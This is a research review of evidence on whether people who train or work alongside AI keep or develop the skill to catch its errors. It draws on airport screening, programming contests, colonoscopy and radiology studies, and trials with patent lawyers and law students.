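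Planting errors is a more promising way to measure trainees' ability to catch errors than to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

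### Fake bombs at the airport

Airports have used seeded errors in live work for decades. Under a system called threat image projection, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the system shows whether it was fake. If it was, she checks the bag again without the added image. Many European airports, following EU rules, send screeners whose hit rate is too low for more training, and they must pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

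In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) checked whether the scores are meaningful, using 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About a hundred fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect the individual, which took 214 fakes on average. More fakes were needed as the screeners improved, because the test can no longer tell people apart once nearly everyone finds nine fakes in ten.

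The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners with higher scores on the fakes found more of these items. But hit rates were higher on the fakes than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

One reason may be that some of the fake images are recognizable as fakes. Professional screeners rated 600 of the images for Riz à Porta and colleagues, and their ratings implied that 34% of fakes contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. People could learn to spot these signs of fakery instead of the threat. A partner who inserts errors into AI summaries by hand could easily cause the same problem, so reusing errors that AI systems have actually made would be safer.

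The airports' other weakness is that they often record only hits. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that the rate at which individual screeners raised the alarm with no fake threat present ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of the hit rates therefore partly reflected how readily screeners raised the alarm. For checked luggage, airports can also insert complete images of harmless bags to measure the false-alarm rate properly.

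A law firm could copy most of this. If a trainee reviewed twenty summaries a day and 3% of them contained a planted error, she would see a hundred planted errors in about eight months. The firm would have to remove every planted error before the summary reached a client, and have someone look at the scores. GAO (2016), the audit office of the US Congress, had to recommend that the agency that runs US airport screening collect complete results and analyse them nationally.

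### Evidence from programming contests

Unaided tests are simpler to run, and Yao's study of competitive programmers gives some idea of what they add to a record of work done with AI. The study covers 2018 to 2025 and follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise programming problems and enter rated contests. Codeforces has no effective way to stop people from using AI. Yao linked 2,480 of the users to the entry lists of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both prohibit AI in their qualifying rounds and in their finals, which are supervised.

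Yao could not observe who used AI and had to infer it from how people practised. A programmer working alone usually submits a solution, sees it fail, finds the bug and tries again. Someone who submits an AI system's solution often succeeds at once, and if it fails may struggle to debug code that someone else, or something else, wrote. Yao therefore combined three habits into a signature of AI-style practice:

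- solving more problems at the first attempt;
- making fewer attempts per solved problem;
- making fewer retries within thirty minutes of a failure.

Users who entered their first rated contest after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021 moved towards this signature more than those who started in 2015–2018. AI may not be the whole reason, because users who started shortly before Copilot solved about as many problems at the first attempt as those who started after it, at the same stage of their careers. The gap was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer.

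In the open pool, users with a stronger signature improved more slowly. Among 5,283 active users not on the elite lists, those with a signature one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among 1,407 active users on the lists, Yao found no clear association. The difference between the groups was close to zero for people who started before 2019 and largest for those who started after Copilot's release.

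At the ICPC, the association was reversed. Among contestants who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more for each standard deviation of shift, compared with an average of 4.8 solved. This group had only 67 contestants.

Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their own effort in practice, while others keep making the effort and use AI for hints and explanations. Both leave similar traces on Codeforces. The qualifying rounds then remove most of those who let AI do the practising, so among the remaining contestants, those whose practice shows signs of AI use tend to be more skilled. If this is right, two trainees with the same record of AI-assisted work may differ greatly in ability, and an employer will find out only by having them work without AI for a while.

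The explanation fits the results, but the results are correlational and some are fragile. The difference between listed and unlisted users only just reached statistical significance. Listed users also dropped out of the sample more often, and when Yao included less active users, the signature was associated with slower improvement among listed users too. University coaching could explain part of the contrast. Even if the qualifying rounds separate the two groups, they may only reveal skill that people already had. Some contestants may practise harder because they know a test without AI is coming, but Yao's data can't show how many. Contest scores also don't measure whether these programmers can find faults in AI-written code.

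### Licensing examinations

Medical board and bar examinations also prohibit AI, so they test whether a candidate can answer the questions unaided. Yao conjectures that they will separate the two kinds of AI user, as the contests seem to do. But the settings differ, because candidates for a licence sit alone, need only pass, can try again, and have every reason to prepare for that particular test. Some universities may also move towards testing students without AI. In August 2026 a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended supervised and oral examinations, and suggested that courses whose main assessment prohibits AI could allow unrestricted AI use on assignments.

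A new lawyer could pass such an examination and still approve an incorrect lease summary. To test checking, examiners would have to add a paper of AI-written work with an undisclosed number of faults, and deduct marks both for missed faults and for sound passages flagged as faulty. Even a long paper with thirty faults would give only a rough score, because a candidate who found 21 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 51% to 85%. Such a paper could identify very weak checkers before they are licensed, but distinguishing adequate checkers from good ones would require planting errors in the work they check on the job for months.

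## Do doctors who train alongside AI learn to see its mistakes?

A direct test would be to train some doctors with AI and others without it, then ask both groups to review AI output that contains known errors. Researchers don't seem to have done this yet, but they have studied how experienced doctors work when the AI is off, how trainees perform with it, and how often doctors follow its wrong advice.

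### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021 and then ran it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

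All 19 doctors were fully trained, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so the study measured experts' unaided work. If AI caused the decline, this is deskilling. It isn't direct evidence about never-skilling, because these doctors had learned the work long before the system arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a later study, wrongly describes the Polish decline as concentrated among less experienced doctors.

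A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou considers this an important gap in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

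Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations when the AI was on. That is also below the 28.4% they found before the system arrived, though chance could explain the difference. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. The low rate even with AI suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been looking less carefully, whether or not the AI was on.

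The fall was also uneven. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall decline. The fourteen men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. People with unusually high scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, which could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the average fell. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the losses were mostly among less dangerous growths.

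Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less across the colonoscopy image when AI was marking it. On this account, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looked like but searched for it less thoroughly. That seems more plausible than forgetting in three months what they had practised for decades. If so, they would need a reason to search carefully, which more lessons in recognising adenomas would not give them.

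### What happened when the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

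| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. In the final phase, after it was removed, they were about as likely to find a polyp as at the start, after adjustment for differences in their patients. Their unadjusted figure was higher, but they saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease in that phase. The experienced doctors showed no reliable change at any point. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit of AI to persist after its removal, but it didn't clearly do so for either group.

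The Polish and Norwegian studies, which both involved Yuichi Mori, may have compatible results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital worried about a computer failure lasting some weeks, but it matters less to one that uses AI every day, because its doctors would remain in the same position as the Polish doctors.

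The Norwegian result is also imprecise for the seven less experienced doctors, whose odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by about a fifth or risen by about a third. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. On average, the doctors had been in the trial 17 months longer at the final examinations than at the first ones, so extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and more without AI in its first phase, so they were not complete beginners when they started using AI.

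*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, also found no decline. It followed one centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. The study involved 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found many adenomas before the system was installed kept improving, and those who had found few stayed at about the same level. The study excluded examinations by novices, and the editorial notes that the study's authors included developers of the AI system.

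### Trainees who learned with AI

The closest thing so far to a direct test of never-skilling is a small study from a single Polish centre, and its result was the opposite of what never-skilling predicts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. All six had performed at least 500 supervised procedures during training. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

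The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat growths that are easy to miss. They seem to have taken about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, though the times were missing for 38% of examinations.

Orzeszko and colleagues offer an explanation. The AI system often marks harmless spots, which annoys experienced doctors. A trainee has to look closely at each one to decide whether it is a growth, and may keep the habit of looking closely once the system is off. If this is right, the false alarms gave trainees hundreds of chances to practice judging the AI's output, and they might have learned less with a more accurate system.

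The comparison involves 6,000 patients but only six doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points, two random groups of three doctors would differ by at least as much as these did more than a quarter of the time. The researchers did not assign the doctors to their training at random, the doctors had various mentors, and nobody recorded how good each doctor was during training. The study is a reason to doubt that learning with AI always harms trainees, but it is weak evidence that AI makes them better.

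Colonoscopy may also be an unusually favourable case, because the AI leaves most of the work to the trainee, who still has to steer the camera, watch the whole image and judge every area the AI marks. Software that drafts a diagnosis from a patient's notes does the part that a resident is supposed to practise. Good results with AI that marks images therefore don't show that residents can learn to diagnose by working with AI that proposes diagnoses.

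### Better work with AI is not yet learning

Optimists argue that AI can teach doctors while they work. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026), a review by orthopaedic surgeons and other researchers, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues describe a cycle of "micro-learning" in which a doctor has to review each AI suggestion and confirm or override it. They consider never-skilling a greater long-term danger than deskilling, but think that well-designed AI can improve trainees' skills.

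Their evidence for this includes *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight radiology residents at a large Italian hospital, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents scored lung damage from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. They scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available on request, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen. Five specialists had already agreed on the right scores.

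Residents asked for the AI's help in 70% of the cases where they had a choice. They made smaller errors with AI than without it. They also agreed with one another more, with the agreement statistic rising from 0.665 without AI to 0.813 with AI always on (1 would mean that they always gave the same score). The residents therefore worked better with a tool that was more accurate than the average radiologist, but nobody tested them without AI afterwards, so we can't tell whether they learned anything from it.

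The Italian study also examined how residents scored X-rays when the AI was wrong. The specialists had set two points as the largest acceptable error. When the AI was off by two to three points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. Beyond three points, the third-year residents' errors levelled off and the first-years' shrank. Savardi and colleagues describe this as resilience to AI errors. But residents may have noticed the AI's errors only when they were large, much as the experts reviewing teaching videos in *EduPanel* caught more of the large errors than the small ones. The study can't show which explanation is right, because no resident scored the same image both with and without the AI. An X-ray that confuses the AI may also confuse a resident, so the two could make similar errors without the resident copying the AI.

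Other studies also find that trainees do better while AI is helping them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, found that students with a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than students without one. They also outperformed the model alone, so they must have added something to its answers. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another randomised trial, found a benefit for junior doctors. These are good reasons to give trainees AI when they treat patients. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did better with AI, and their advantage largely disappeared when they no longer had it.

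Two studies of medical students seem to conflict on whether AI helps them think. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) in *npj Digital Medicine*, compares them. In one, Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior students through twelve months of hospital placements, where the students used AI to support diagnosis under the supervision of senior doctors. Students who engaged more with the AI later reported knowing more about AI, and those students in turn reported better critical thinking. The link was weaker for students with little experience of AI.

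Teng and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 111 students who had not yet begun clinical training. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients, in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group had no help, another saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw wrong ones that sounded authoritative. The correct explanations did not improve scores, and the wrong ones clearly lowered them. Students who saw wrong explanations also tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right, so their doubts would have been a poor guide to when they needed help.

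Ong and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from supervision, or from Xin's students working actively through cases while Teng's read finished answers. A simpler possibility is that the studies measured different things. Xin and colleagues relied on students' opinions of their own abilities, and tested neither their unaided work nor their ability to catch errors. Teng and colleagues measured students' performance with AI output that was sometimes deliberately wrong, which comes close to an error-catching test. Their result is more informative about checking, but it covers only beginners in a single session and can't show what a year of practice would have done.

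### Wrong advice and experience

An earlier experiment compared how doctors at different career stages respond to wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) by how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, includes the experiment among the main evidence that AI can harm doctors' performance.

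The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The groups therefore performed about equally well when the suggestion was right. The most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the right category when it was wrong, but they still got more than half of these images wrong.

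This is some of the best evidence that experience helps people catch AI errors, but it doesn't show what kind of experience is needed. The veterans had spent years reading mammograms without AI, and they may also have been more confident or more willing to disagree than the juniors. The experiment also had no round without advice, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions improving accuracy, and the figures overstate the harm from wrong ones.

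Later work has partly filled that gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below that baseline. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Written or visual explanations of the AI's reasoning don't reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

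Teaching doctors about AI doesn't solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a language model's errors. The trial makes it less reassuring that Xin's students who reported knowing more about AI also reported thinking more critically. A doctor may know that language models invent things and still not notice that a particular answer is wrong.

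Doctors can also reject AI output that is right. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, made little difference to physicians' scores on written diagnostic cases. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

### The older case of the electrocardiogram

Doctors have used computer interpretations of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for far longer than they have used chatbots. Work on computer reading began in the 1950s, and hospital machines now routinely print a suggested interpretation with the recording. This history offers some clues but no clear answer about whether doctors lose the ability to read electrocardiograms when a machine reads them first.

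Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians, from newly qualified doctors to consultants. Most did not trust the machines. Several said their teachers had told them to ignore the printed interpretation, and one recalled this as probably the first thing they learned about reading a trace. A few read the trace themselves, then checked their reading against the machine's. By these accounts, the machine's interpretation had not replaced the doctor's own.

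If these accounts are typical, the machines may have done little damage because they were not good enough to rely on, so doctors had to keep practising. The same interviews suggest that this could change. The clinicians were hopeful about newer AI, and most said they would not need to understand how it reached its conclusions if it was accurate. Some feared that doctors would then stop practising interpretation, and that juniors who trained with the system would never acquire certain skills. This matches Bainbridge's argument that the most reliable automation leaves its operators with the least practice.

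Distrusting the machine also has a drawback. One junior doctor described a trace on which the machine had printed a warning of a major heart attack. The doctor could see no sign of one and was terrified. A rule to ignore the machine gives trainees practice in reading traces, but it doesn't teach them what to do when their reading differs from the machine's, which is when a checker's judgment matters.

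Interviews can't show whether doctors today read electrocardiograms better or worse than doctors did before hospitals adopted the machines. Researchers would need to compare both generations' results on the same unaided test, or compare hospitals that adopted the machines at different times. The precedent therefore supports a reasonable guess about why doctors might keep their skill when automation is poor, but it doesn't provide a measured rate at which they would lose it if automation were good.

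### How much direct evidence of never-skilling exists?

There is very little direct evidence on never-skilling in medicine. It comes mainly from Orzeszko's six doctors and the less experienced Norwegian doctors, and it doesn't clearly point towards harm.

Sánchez looked for studies of how doctors perform without AI after being exposed to it. Only one of the nine main studies in his review tested this, the Polish study of experienced doctors. He chose studies by judgment and did not aim to be exhaustive, but such studies are scarce. Warnings about trainees often rest on even less evidence. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, the concern that fluent AI answers encourage learners to accept them too early comes largely from opinion pieces and surveys.

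The shortage of evidence doesn't mean that trainees are safe. Residents who have used capable language models throughout their training have only recently begun to qualify, so researchers have had little time to study them. Most existing studies also concern finding or grading something visible in an image, and few concern the slower work of taking a history, forming a diagnosis and revising it, where AI could replace most of a resident's own thinking.

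It would be fairly easy to measure how well doctors catch AI errors in colonoscopy. Orzeszko's six doctors, for example, could watch recorded examinations in which the AI had missed some growths and marked some harmless folds. Their unaided detection rates suggest that those who trained with AI might find more of the missed growths, but people may search differently when a system is already marking the screen. Six doctors would be enough only for a pilot, and a convincing test would need dozens of trainees randomly assigned to learn with or without AI.

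## Do junior lawyers who draft with AI gain judgment?

Most of the medical studies tested how well doctors did the work, with or without AI. A trial in patent law came closer to testing how well people check AI's work. Lawyers worked for three months with or without an AI writing tool, and then all of them corrected a faulty AI-written document unaided. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool corrected the document better than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not.

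A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent will protect. Small choices of wording can narrow that protection. If an application for a folding bicycle says that the hinge "must" be made of steel, a competitor might copy the design in aluminium without infringing the patent. Patent lawyers use the term "patent profanity" for words like "must" and "essential", according to Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the trial. Lawyers are also responsible for such mistakes when AI makes them. Guidance issued by the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2024 requires practitioners who use AI to still check the accuracy of what they submit, according to Nordqvist (2026), *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

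### Three months with a writing tool

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers recruited 133 lawyers from 11 American firms that regularly write patents for Google. They randomly chose about two thirds of the lawyers in each firm to receive the AI tool. It could rewrite a passage on request, insert a sentence, look for inconsistencies, and comment on a draft as an editor, an expert or a reader might. The lawyers still wrote the documents themselves, so the trial is less informative about AI systems that produce a complete draft.

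After ten days, everyone drafted part of a patent application for a fictional invention from the inventor's notes and drawings. After 90 days, they did the same for a harder invention. The AI group could use the tool both times. Patent attorneys at an independent firm scored the drafts without knowing which lawyers had used AI. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means wording the claims flexibly enough to protect as much as possible.

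The AI group's drafts were better than the control group's by 0.34 SD after ten days and by 0.38 SD after 90. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the improvement came mainly from fewer weak drafts, with little increase in excellent ones. The AI group also finished the first task in about 100 minutes, compared with about 110 for the control group. Juniors, meaning lawyers with less than seven years' experience, seemed to gain more from the tool than seniors, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

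### Correcting an AI's draft without AI

In the last task, the lawyers had to redline a document without using AI. Redlining means marking corrections directly on the text. The document was a fictional patent application that an AI system had written, with many errors of substance and style. The lawyers corrected five parts of it, including the claims, and added five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

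Redlining is much closer to a checker's job than drafting is, but it isn't quite a test of catching errors. Park describes the attorneys scoring it on the same five criteria as the drafts, so the scores combine finding faults with repairing them. They don't show how often a lawyer changed something that was already right, and someone who rewrote every sentence well could score highly without telling the good sentences from the bad. A lawyer who opens a draft full of errors also soon realises that there is plenty to find. She might still miss a single wrong definition in an otherwise good application, since people overlook more targets when they are rare.

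Seniors who had used the tool scored 0.45 SD higher on this task than seniors who had not. Juniors' average scores were about the same with or without the tool, but far fewer juniors in the AI group had mediocre scores. More had poor or good scores, though top scores were no more common. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI was a springboard for some juniors and a cushion for others, which resembles Yao's explanation for the programming contests. Dolan notes that Autor and colleagues could not determine why the effect differed among juniors.

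Autor draws a broad conclusion from this in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. He calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already had a basic mental model of the work improved their own skills by using it. This is plausible because when the tool suggests a different wording for a claim, a senior can see what the change gains or gives away, and may remember it, while a junior may notice only that the new version sounds better.

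However, the seniors may have become familiar with the errors AI makes rather than gained better legal judgment. They had spent three months reading an AI system's suggestions, and the document they corrected was also written by AI. That familiarity would be valuable in a checker, but it might not last when the AI system changes. Having the lawyers also correct a faulty draft written by a person would have helped separate the two explanations.

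### What 24 juniors can show

The junior result rests on very few people. These are the numbers who completed each part of the trial:

| | With the AI tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers assigned to each group | 90 | 43 |
| Completed the first drafting task | 70 | 35 |
| Completed the second drafting task | 67 | 31 |
| Completed the redlining task | 62 | 29 |
| Juniors who completed the redlining task | 17 | 7 |

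If scores within each group vary by about one standard deviation (SD), a comparison of 17 people with 7 has a margin of error of about 0.9 SD either way. An average difference near zero is therefore compatible with AI having helped juniors as much as it helped seniors, or having harmed them by the same amount, so the trial doesn't establish that juniors and seniors responded differently. The researchers would have needed about 170 juniors for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.45 SD among them. The senior result is also uncertain, with a margin of about 0.5 SD by the same rough arithmetic, although comparing lawyers within the same firm could narrow that.

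The wider spread of junior scores is even harder to interpret. The control group had only seven juniors, so moving one from the middle to an extreme changes the group's proportions by 14 percentage points. Individual scores were also noisy. Two attorneys scored each piece of work, and their scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59. The average of two such scores has a reliability of roughly 0.64 to 0.74, below the 0.8 that Buser and colleagues wanted before an airport made decisions about an individual screener. Some juniors with very good or very poor scores may have been lucky or unlucky with their graders.

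Almost a third of the lawyers who entered the trial did not complete it. The dropout rates were similar, 31% with AI and 33% without, which is reassuring, but the lawyers who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other. With so few juniors, a handful of dropouts could change the result. If three more control juniors had finished and scored one standard deviation (SD) above the other seven, the control juniors' average would have risen by 0.3 SD, and the AI juniors would have appeared to fall behind.

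The two groups of juniors may also have differed from the start. The researchers balanced the random assignment by experience, but they divided each firm at its own median rather than at seven years. An early redlining task would have revealed any difference. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, included such a task and a sample of up to 350 lawyers. In the trial as run, the lawyers redlined only at the end. The result is a reason not to assume that juniors learn to check by drafting with AI, but it is weak evidence that they don't.

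### Google's part in the trial

Google built the tool, ran the study and paid for it, and it employs all six of Autor's co-authors. Autor holds a visiting fellowship there. Lichtenberg reports that Google's representatives called the paper independent research by Autor, but according to the paper, MIT's human-subjects research committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research. The law firms also had an interest in the outcome, since Google is their client, and their lawyers may have wanted to do well with its product.

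The registered plan lists Google's goals for acquiring users as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the control group. The uneven split made the comparison among juniors only slightly less precise. With 12 of the 24 juniors in each group, the margin of error would still have been about 0.8 SD.

Google sells AI tools, so its involvement calls for more caution about the better drafts and the seniors' improvement than about the juniors' lack of improvement. The independent graders and the registered plan also limited how far anyone could influence the scores. The small number of juniors weakens the junior result much more than Google's involvement does.

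### Law students who used AI to read

A trial with less experienced participants, about 100 upper-level law students, had a more encouraging result. University of Minnesota law professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran the trial and published it in 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes the main stages.

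First, the students summarised the law on a topic from a packet of sources. One group used AI, while the comparison group read the packet and wrote the summary themselves. The AI group worked faster, and its summaries were 50% to 70% better. Everyone then analysed a client's problem under that law without AI. The students who had used AI earlier did better again, although the professors had predicted that they would do worse.

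In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributes the result to the stronger understanding of the governing law that students gained from AI. This suggests that people can use AI to read and still learn the material. But the client's problem involved the law the students had just studied, and students who start with a clearer account of a rule will usually apply it better. They may be no better at working through the next packet alone. To test that, the professors would have had to give both groups a new packet and no AI.

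In a comment on the philosophy blog post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (Leiter Reports, 2026), one reader questioned whether the trial was fair to the comparison group, objecting that 75 minutes was too short for students to absorb the sources and write a memo. On this view, the trial showed only that reading with AI beats hurried reading. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages long and the memo about 750 words. The professors had tested the time limit beforehand, and they paid students for good performance. They also had no motive to handicap the comparison group, since they had expected it to win.

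Schwarcz added that the comparison group took 69.46 minutes on average, which he thought meant they were not short of time. The critic pointed out that this covered both reading and writing, and that the AI group had averaged 61 minutes. Schwarcz acknowledged that the professors could not tell how long anyone had spent reading. He said they had meant time to be a factor, because lawyers often work under tight deadlines.

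The critic has the stronger argument about timing. With an average so close to the limit, many students must have used nearly all the time allowed, and some may have skimmed the packet to leave time for writing. Schwarcz's reply is reasonable for comparing ways of working to a deadline. It is less helpful for training, where a firm could instead give a junior two days with the sources and have a senior correct the memo.

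Another reader on Leiter Reports distinguished applying a given legal framework from building one to suit the situation. A lawyer advising a client in an emotionally and strategically complicated dispute has to build one. The students' tasks mostly required applying a given framework, and the reader suspected that AI helps more with that.

### When AI revision makes good work worse

In the final stage of the Minnesota trial, all the students used AI to revise their memos. The revisions often improved weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse. Nobody planted errors in the AI's suggestions, but deciding which changes to accept was still something like checking. When a strong memo got worse, its writer had accepted a harmful change, so even a student who can produce good work alone may be a poor judge of AI revisions to it.

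This pattern could also have arisen without any effect from AI. Unusually high and unusually low scores both tend to move towards the average the next time, as with the Polish doctors' detection rates. Everyone revised with AI, so the trial had no comparison group to show how much of the change was due to AI. The professors' warning against letting AI replace careful thought is sensible, but this stage supports it less strongly than a comparison between revising with and without AI would have.

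### Why the two trials seem to disagree

The law students showed an average gain after using AI, but the patent juniors did not. Experience cannot explain this by itself, because if people need experience before they can learn from AI, the students should have gained even less than the juniors.

The tests themselves may explain more of the difference in results. The students used AI to understand some material and answered a question about it shortly afterwards. The lawyers used AI on their ordinary cases for three months, then corrected a document about an invention they had never seen. Knowing a particular rule could produce the students' result, but the lawyers needed a skill that transferred to a new case. The students' task was also tightly structured, with AI helping at one step, while the lawyers could decide when to use the tool and how much to think about its suggestions.

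It is also possible that the two studies do not disagree. The patent trial's estimate for juniors is so imprecise that they could have gained as much as the seniors did. The Minnesota students never had to find faults in someone else's work, so they might have shown no improvement at redlining either. The patent trial is more relevant to deciding who can check AI output, but it included too few juniors to settle the question.

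### How fast judgment grows

If Roberts and Wilkins are right that legal judgment takes years or decades to develop, both trials were also far too short. People can learn a tool in three months, but that isn't enough time to see whether their judgment grows.

Suppose a lawyer's ability to correct drafts improves steadily by one standard deviation (SD) over the first seven years of practice. If AI stopped juniors from learning altogether, they would end a three-month trial only about 0.04 SD behind the control group. Detecting a gap that small would take tens of thousands of lawyers, so a trial like Autor's could fail to detect the harm that worries Roberts and Wilkins even if it were happening in full.

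On the same assumption, the seniors' gain of 0.45 SD would equal about three years of a junior's normal growth. That is reason to suspect that chance inflated the result, or that the seniors picked up something that takes less time to learn than judgment, such as the typical faults of AI drafts.

The counter-argument is that juniors have developed judgment slowly only because they gained experience slowly. AI can explain an unfamiliar clause immediately, criticise a draft at any hour, and play the witness in a simulated deposition, so a junior might gain in two years the experience that used to take ten. The Minnesota trial supports a small part of this argument, since students seemed to understand the law better after little more than an hour with AI.

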